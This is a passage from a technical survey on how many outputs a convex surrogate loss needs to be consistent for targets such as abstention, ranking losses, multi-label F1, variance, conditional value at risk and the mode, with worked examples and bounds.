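so q_y is at most 1/2 and abstaining is correct on the entire flat. If instead some label y has probability at least 1/2 under p, the distributions with q_y = p_y form a 1-flat on which y stays correct. Every distribution therefore passes the test with d = 2, however many labels there are.

The test does reach 2 for every n ≥ 3, though not always at the uniform distribution. With four labels, the distributions that give the first two a total probability of 1/2 form a 1-flat that passes through the uniform distribution, and abstaining is correct everywhere on it. No such 1-flat passes through (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), because no group of those probabilities sums to 1/2.

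| Labels | Feasible-directions bound | Best d-flat bound | Outputs of the cube surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Ramaswamy and Agarwal conjecture that the true dimension grows like log n. Finocchiaro's thesis has two further relevant results, both from work published before the d-flat theorem.

The thesis shows that a finite target loss has a calibrated convex surrogate on the real line exactly when its answers can be ordered so that only the level sets of adjacent answers meet in the interior of the probability simplex. The level set for abstaining borders that of every label, so no such order exists with three or more labels.

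The thesis also gives a bound for five or more labels, but only for a narrower class of surrogates. A piecewise-linear convex surrogate embeds a target loss if each answer has a corresponding prediction with the same loss on every outcome, and that prediction is optimal exactly when the answer is. The cube surrogate, once halved, embeds the abstain loss. The embedding dimension is the smallest number of outputs for which such a surrogate exists. Finocchiaro proves that it is at least 3 for abstaining with five or more labels, and so exactly 3 for five to eight. The proof uses the fact that the level set of the prediction corresponding to abstaining must equal the whole abstaining region, whereas the d-flat test requires only a flat inside that region. Finocchiaro expresses this stronger requirement as a system of quadratic inequalities and shows that the system has no solution with five labels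 and two outputs.

Other convex surrogates could split the abstaining region among many predictions, so this result doesn't rule out that one of them needs only two outputs. An embedding is one kind of consistent convex surrogate, so the embedding dimension is an upper bound on the convex consistency dimension. The 2021 preprint mistakenly calls it a lower bound. As of the 2022 thesis, nobody had shown whether five labels require a third output.

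### Ranking

Finocchiaro and colleagues mention ranking as a setting with many possible answers, but neither their preprint nor the thesis chapter analyzes a ranking loss. The known bounds for ranking come from Ramaswamy and Agarwal. Since the d-flat theorem implies the feasible-directions bound, it also implies these ranking bounds for minimizable surrogates.

In their setting, a search engine must rank r documents for a query. The usual method learns one score per document and sorts by score. This method can be consistent for some losses but not for others.

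| Loss | What the outcome records | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outputs for ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) | A relevance grade for each document | None given | r | At most 10 |
| Pairwise disagreement | Preferences between pairs of documents | r(r − 1)/2 − 2 | r(r − 1)/2 | 43 to 45 |
| Mean average precision (MAP) | Which documents are relevant | r(r − 1)/2 − 4 | r(r + 1)/2 | 41 to 55 |

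NDCG is higher when highly graded documents are near the top. Each document contributes its own gain, discounted by position, so the expected loss for r documents depends on only r expected gains, and one score per document is enough. Pairwise disagreement counts the preferences that a ranking reverses. Its expected value depends on the net expected preference between the two documents in each pair, which takes one number per pair. Under MAP, a relevant document contributes more when other relevant documents rank above it, so the expected loss also depends on pairs of documents.

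For pairwise disagreement and MAP, all rankings tie at the uniform distribution over outcomes. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that when all answers tie at an interior distribution p, the convex calibration dimension is at least the affine dimension minus one. A slightly tighter count raises this lower bound to the affine dimension itself. A feasible direction must be orthogonal to every difference between two columns of the loss matrix, and its entries must sum to zero. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, since p is orthogonal to all these differences but its entries sum to 1. Counting it separately therefore removes one more dimension from S(p). For pairwise disagreement the affine dimension is r(r − 1)/2, so ten documents need exactly 45 outputs.

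Calauzènes and colleagues had already proved in 2012 that no convex surrogate with one score per document is calibrated for pairwise disagreement or MAP if the link sorts the scores. That left open whether a different link could work. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's bounds hold for every link, so once there are enough documents, they rule out all convex surrogates with one score per document. With the tighter count, this happens for pairwise disagreement from four documents on, and four documents need six outputs.

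### A quadratic bound for multi-label classification

The feasible-directions bound is still producing new results. In multi-label classification, the outcome A and the answer B are both subsets of s labels, such as the topics of a news article. The F1 score of B is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and the loss is 1 minus this score. Earlier calibrated surrogates used s² + 1 outputs, and Zhang (2026), in *Exact Rank and Convex Calibration Dimension Lower Bounds*, shows that quadratic growth is unavoidable:

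$$\Big(\tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3} - o(1)\Big)s^2 \;\le\; \text{convex calibration dimension} \;\le\; s^2 - s + 1,$$

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as s grows. The upper bound is the affine dimension of the loss matrix, which Zhang calculates exactly. For the lower bound, the argument used for ranking isn't available, because even with two labels no interior distribution makes all answers tie. Zhang instead constructs a distribution under which the correct answers are exactly the sets that contain a fixed core of about a third of the labels. This distribution gives positive probability only to non-empty outcomes up to a certain size, so the bound counts only those. With 30 labels, Zhang's exact formula gives at least 340 outputs and at most 871, although there are more than a billion possible label sets.

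### Getting by with fewer outputs

All these lower bounds assume that the surrogate must work for every distribution. In *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (2024), another version of their paper on multiclass classification, Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues argue that the distributions that the bounds depend on rarely occur in practice. They study partial consistency, which requires a surrogate to work only for a restricted set of distributions.

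Nueve and colleagues place the n labels at the corners of a polytope in d dimensions. The loss is the squared distance from the prediction to the true label's corner. The optimal prediction is then the average of the corners, weighted by the label probabilities, and the link picks the nearest corner. Suppose four labels sit at the corners of a square. The centre is optimal when two opposite labels have probability 1/2 each, and also when the other two do. Whichever label the link chooses at the centre has probability zero in one of these cases. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination and prove that their construction always has one when d is less than n − 1.

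They also prove that every such placement is calibrated if one label is likely enough. On the square, a probability above 1/2 is sufficient, because the average then falls in that label's quadrant. The same reasoning works on a cube in any dimension, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ outputs can classify correctly whenever some label has a majority. This is consistent with the n − 1 bound for 0-1 loss, which comes from the uniform distribution, where no label has a majority when there are more than two labels.

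Another option is to divide the task among several surrogate problems. Nueve and colleagues show that problems with n/2 outputs each can together identify the most likely label under every distribution, and even rank all the labels by probability. The number of problems grows as n². Each one is smaller and they can run in parallel, but the total computation may well be larger.

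## Continuous statistics: variance, conditional value at risk and the mode

With n possible outcomes, n − 1 outputs are always enough. When the outcome can be any real number, such as next month's return on an investment, this limit no longer applies, and a statistic might need any number of outputs, or infinitely many.

### Identifiable properties and the open question

Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *On Elicitation Complexity*, asked how many numbers a loss must elicit in order to compute a given statistic from them. They argued that whether a loss can elicit the statistic is the wrong question, because one can always elicit the whole distribution and compute the statistic from it. The answer to their question depends on which intermediate properties one allows. Without some restriction, every statistic would need only one number, because a single real number can in principle encode an entire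 distribution.

Frongillo and Kash restricted the count to identifiable properties. A property Γ with k coordinates is identifiable if there is a function V, also with k coordinates, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_p V(r,Y) = 0 \iff \Gamma(p) = r.$$

For example, V(r, y) = y − r identifies the mean. Each level set of an identifiable property is a k-flat. Frongillo and Kash proved that a risk measure needs more than k numbers by showing that some of its level sets curve too much to contain a k-flat.

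This didn't settle the question for convex surrogates, because a convex loss with kinks often elicits a property that isn't identifiable. For example, the level set of hinge loss for u = 1 contains the spam probabilities from 1/2 to 1. It is neither a single point nor the whole range, so it isn't a 1-flat. Frongillo and Kash left bounds for convex surrogates as an open question.

Finocchiaro and colleagues answer it with the d-flat theorem. A convex surrogate's level sets are unions of d-flats, so they cannot fit inside a target level set that contains no d-flat. The older proofs mostly rely on a level set containing a flat, so they still work with small changes.

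### Variance

Finocchiaro illustrates the variance with an outcome Y that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean of Y is 0.1 and the mean of Y² is 0.7, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.1² = 0.69.

To see the shape of this level set, describe each distribution by its mean m and its second moment s, the mean of Y². Both are linear in the probabilities and together they determine the distribution, so straight lines in the triangle of distributions are still straight lines in terms of m and s. The distributions with variance 0.69 satisfy

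$$s = 0.69 + m^2,$$

which is part of a parabola. A straight line meets a parabola at most twice, so no line across the triangle stays in the level set. By the d-flat test, one output is not enough.

Two are enough, with the convex surrogate and link

$$L(r,y) = (r_1-y)^2 + (r_2-y^2)^2, \qquad \psi(r) = r_2 - r_1^2.$$

The best prediction is the first two moments, here (0.1, 0.7), and the link turns them into the variance, 0.7 − 0.1² = 0.69. The convex consistency dimension of the variance is therefore exactly 2.

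This lower bound doesn't follow from the fact that no loss elicits the variance. No loss elicits the square of the mean either, because its level sets aren't convex: it is 1 if the outcome is certainly −1 or certainly 1, but 0 for a fair coin toss between them. Yet the squared mean needs only one output, since one can estimate the mean with squared loss and square the result. The variance might also have been a function of some other single number that can be estimated this way. Finocchiaro and colleagues describe even this simple bound for convex surrogates as new.

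### Bayes risks

The variance is an example of a Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve under a given distribution:

$$\underline{L}(p) = \inf_r \mathbb{E}_p L(r,Y).$$

The variance is the expected squared loss of predicting the mean. It is an example of a Bayes risk, which is the expected loss of the best possible prediction. A Bayes risk measures the uncertainty that remains after that prediction, so many measures of risk and uncertainty are Bayes risks.

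Finocchiaro and colleagues prove a general lower bound for Bayes risks. Let P be a convex set of densities with the same support, and let L be a convex loss that elicits a single-valued property Γ with d coordinates. Suppose that one of Γ's level sets is a d-flat, defined by E_p V = 0, and that the Bayes risk of L is not constant on it. Suppose also that E_p V takes every value near zero as p varies over P. Then every minimizable convex surrogate that is consistent for the Bayes risk has at least d + 1 outputs.

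The proof starts from the concavity of the Bayes risk. When two distributions with different optimal predictions are mixed in equal parts, the best prediction for the mixture is suboptimal for at least one of them. The mixture's Bayes risk is therefore strictly higher than the average of the two distributions' Bayes risks.

Suppose a convex surrogate with m outputs indirectly elicits the Bayes risk. Each of its level sets is convex, and the Bayes risk is constant on each one because the link assigns one value to each prediction. If a level set contained two distributions with different values of Γ, it would also contain their mixture, which has a higher Bayes risk. So each surrogate level set must lie inside a single level set of Γ, which means the surrogate's prediction determines Γ as well as the Bayes risk.

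By the d-flat theorem, every distribution in Γ's flat level set lies on an m-flat contained in a surrogate level set, which is itself contained in the level set of Γ. The level set of Γ has d fewer dimensions than P, and an m-flat through the middle of P has at most m fewer, so m is at least d. If m equalled d, then for some distribution the m-flat would coincide with the level set of Γ. The surrogate level set between them would also be the whole level set of Γ, and the Bayes risk would be constant on it, contrary to the assumption. Hence m is at least d + 1. The condition on E_p V excludes flats that only touch the edge of P, where counting equations doesn't give the right dimension.

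For the variance, Γ is the mean and d is 1. Distributions with the same mean can have different variances, so the lower bound is 2. The bound doesn't apply to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, because the mean m then determines the variance, m(1 − m), and one output is enough.

The same reasoning applies to entropy, though only the concavity step is needed. With n outcomes, entropy is the Bayes risk of log loss, which elicits the entire distribution. A convex surrogate from which one can compute the entropy must therefore determine the entire distribution, which takes n − 1 outputs even though entropy is a single number.

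### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, measures how bad the worst outcomes are. If Y is the return on a portfolio and α = 0.05, it is minus the average return in the worst 5% of cases. A regulator that wants to score a bank's risk estimates against actual returns would like a loss for this statistic, but as Frongillo and Kash note in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015), none elicits it. They write it as a Bayes risk:

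$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(p) = \inf_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\tfrac{1}{\alpha}(r-Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r\ge Y\} - r\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a transformed version of pinball loss, the standard loss for estimating quantiles. Its slope in r is −1 below Y and 1/α − 1 above, so it is convex. The expected slope is Pr[Y ≤ r]/α − 1, which is zero when Pr[Y ≤ r] = α. The loss therefore elicits the α-quantile q, the value Y falls below with probability α. Finocchiaro and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, as Pr[Y ≥ q] = α.

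Suppose Y is uniform on [0, 1] and α = 0.05. The expected loss for r between 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\int_0^r (r-y)\,dy - r = 10r^2 - r,$$

which is lowest at r = 0.05, where it equals −0.025. This matches the verbal definition, since the worst 5% of outcomes lie between 0 and 0.05 and average 0.025. With the inequality as printed, the quantile would be 0.95, where the expected loss is 8.075.

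The theorem on Bayes risks applies with d = 1. The distributions whose 5% quantile is 0.05 form a 1-flat, with V(y) equal to 0.95 for y ≤ 0.05 and −0.05 otherwise. Conditional value at risk varies on this flat, because shifting some of the uniform distribution's probability between 0 and 0.05 closer to 0 lowers the average of the worst 5% without moving the quantile. So any convex surrogate that is consistent for conditional value at risk needs at least two outputs.

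Finocchiaro and colleagues require three distributions with increasing quantiles and a fourth whose conditional value at risk differs from the second's. The fourth must also have the same quantile as the second, which the printed statement omits. Without this requirement, the set could consist only of mixtures of two distributions, and a single number would identify each mixture.

Spectral risk measures average conditional value at risk over several levels of α. If there are k levels between 0 and 1, the corresponding loss is a weighted sum of k transformed pinball losses and elicits k quantiles. For a rich enough set of distributions, the lower bound on prediction dimension is k + 1.

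### Does conditional value at risk need a third output?

Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a loss can elicit conditional value at risk and the quantile as a pair, so two outputs are enough if the loss doesn't have to be convex. Fissler's 2017 thesis shows that no convex loss elicits this pair. Finocchiaro and colleagues conjecture that a convex surrogate for conditional value at risk needs at least three outputs, but they don't construct one with any number of outputs.

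Fissler's result doesn't prove the conjecture, because whether a loss is convex depends on which two numbers are used to represent the statistics. For instance, the loss (m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)² elicits the mean m and the variance v, but it isn't convex in m and v. Using the second moment v + m² as the second variable instead of v gives the convex surrogate described above for the variance. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that no such change of variables gives a convex loss for conditional value at risk and the quantile.

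The d-flat test can't supply this proof, because every distribution passes it with d = 2. For any distribution p, the distributions that share p's quantile and its average below that quantile form a 2-flat through p on which conditional value at risk is constant. A proof would have to show that these flats can't all come from one convex surrogate.

In *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, Jia (2026) makes an argument of this kind for central moments, but not for conditional value at risk. The nth central moment is the expected value of (Y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean. Two equations identify the mean and the nth central moment together, so the d-flat test can't prove that more than two outputs are necessary for the fourth central moment either. Jia proves that exactly n numbers are necessary if they must form an identifiable property and be the unique minimiser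 of some expected loss. This settles a 2015 conjecture by Frongillo and Kash.

Jia's proof uses all the level sets of the intermediate property at once. They are the flat pieces of a single convex function, the negative of the loss's Bayes risk, so their directions can't vary independently. Each level set must keep both the mean and the nth central moment constant. The directions that keep them constant change with the mean, and Jia shows that fewer than n numbers are not enough to accommodate all these directions.

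Jia's theorem covers differentiable convex surrogates with a unique minimiser for each distribution, because the gradient of such a surrogate is an identification function. For these surrogates, the fourth central moment requires exactly four outputs, which can estimate the first four moments by squared loss. The theorem excludes hinge loss, which can have several minimisers for the same distribution. The argument also doesn't use convexity of the loss. Any proof of the conjecture about conditional value at risk must use it, because a non-convex loss needs only two numbers. That conjecture appears to be still open as of late 2026.

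### The mode

For a real-valued outcome with a smooth density, the mode is the point where the density is highest. Its level sets are convex, since a mixture of two densities that both peak at r also peaks at r, but Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss elicits it. Dearborn and Frongillo then proved in *On the indirect elicitability of the mode and modal interval* (2019) that no finite number of identifiable coordinates is enough to compute it, and asked whether the same holds for convex losses.

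Their proof uses densities made of separate smooth bumps centred at 0, 4ε, 8ε and so on, each extending ε on either side of its centre. The weights of the bumps decrease slightly from left to right, with the smallest still more than half the largest, so the mode is 0. They then take any k-flat through this density, defined by E_p V = 0, and suppose there are more than k bumps besides the first.

The average of V over each of these other bumps is a vector with k coordinates. Since there are more than k such vectors, some linear combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, equals zero. Changing the bumps' weights in proportion to these coefficients therefore keeps E_p V at zero, as does rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

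We choose the signs so that the largest coefficient in absolute value is positive, and increase the change until the corresponding bump outweighs the first. This requires adding less than half the first bump's weight. No other bump loses weight faster than this one gains it, and all of them started with more than half the first bump's weight, so no weight becomes negative. The new density is still in the flat, but its mode is no longer 0.

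For example, suppose k = 1 and there are three bumps with weights 0.4, 0.32 and 0.28. If V has the same average over the second and third bumps, moving 0.1 of the weight from the third to the second keeps E_p V at zero. The weights become 0.4, 0.42 and 0.18, so the mode moves to 4ε.

So for any k, no k-flat through the original density fits inside the mode's level set. In the NeurIPS version of their work, Finocchiaro and colleagues added the consequence that the mode has infinite convex consistency dimension. The d-flat theorem for real outcomes assumes that all densities have the same support, which isn't true of smooth densities in general. However, mixtures that give positive weight to each of a fixed set of bumps satisfy this assumption, and a surrogate that works for all smooth densities must work for these mixtures. Dearborn and Frongillo also give a version of the construction with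 mixtures of Gaussians, whose support is always the whole real line.

### The modal interval

The same conclusion holds for a statistic that does have a target loss. The modal interval of width 2β is the interval of that width with the highest probability, and the statistic is its midpoint r. The loss that is 1 if |r − y| > β and 0 otherwise elicits this midpoint, because its expected value is the probability that y falls outside the interval. This loss has one output, but it is a step function and so not convex.

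Setting ε = β in the bump construction makes the gaps between bumps as wide as the interval, so the interval can overlap only one bump. The best choice is to centre it on the heaviest bump, which makes the midpoint equal to the mode. Therefore, as with the mode, no convex surrogate with finitely many outputs works for the modal interval.

Under 0-1 loss, finding the most likely of n labels takes n − 1 outputs, which grows without limit as n increases. Finocchiaro points out that one would therefore expect an infinite dimension for a continuous outcome. The bumps illustrate this, since choosing the heaviest of n bumps is the same task as choosing the most likely of n labels.

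These results don't rule out estimating a mode from data. The 2024 survey *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* reports later work showing that the mode is "asymptotically elicitable" as a limit of modal midpoints. Dearborn and Frongillo note that many existing estimators change with the sample size, whereas the impossibility result concerns a fixed loss and a fixed number of outputs. The bump construction also relies on densities with many local peaks. Dearborn and Frongillo leave open whether some loss could even elicit the mode directly for densities with only one peak.

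Minimising the modal-interval loss can also be unreliable with a finite sample. Dearborn and Frongillo drew samples of 10,000 observations from a mixture of two Gaussians, with a higher peak near −2 and a lower one near 2. With an interval of width 0.2, the estimated midpoint was closer to the higher peak in only 447 of 1,000 trials, and narrower intervals did no better. The test is demanding because the peaks differ in height by only about 3%.
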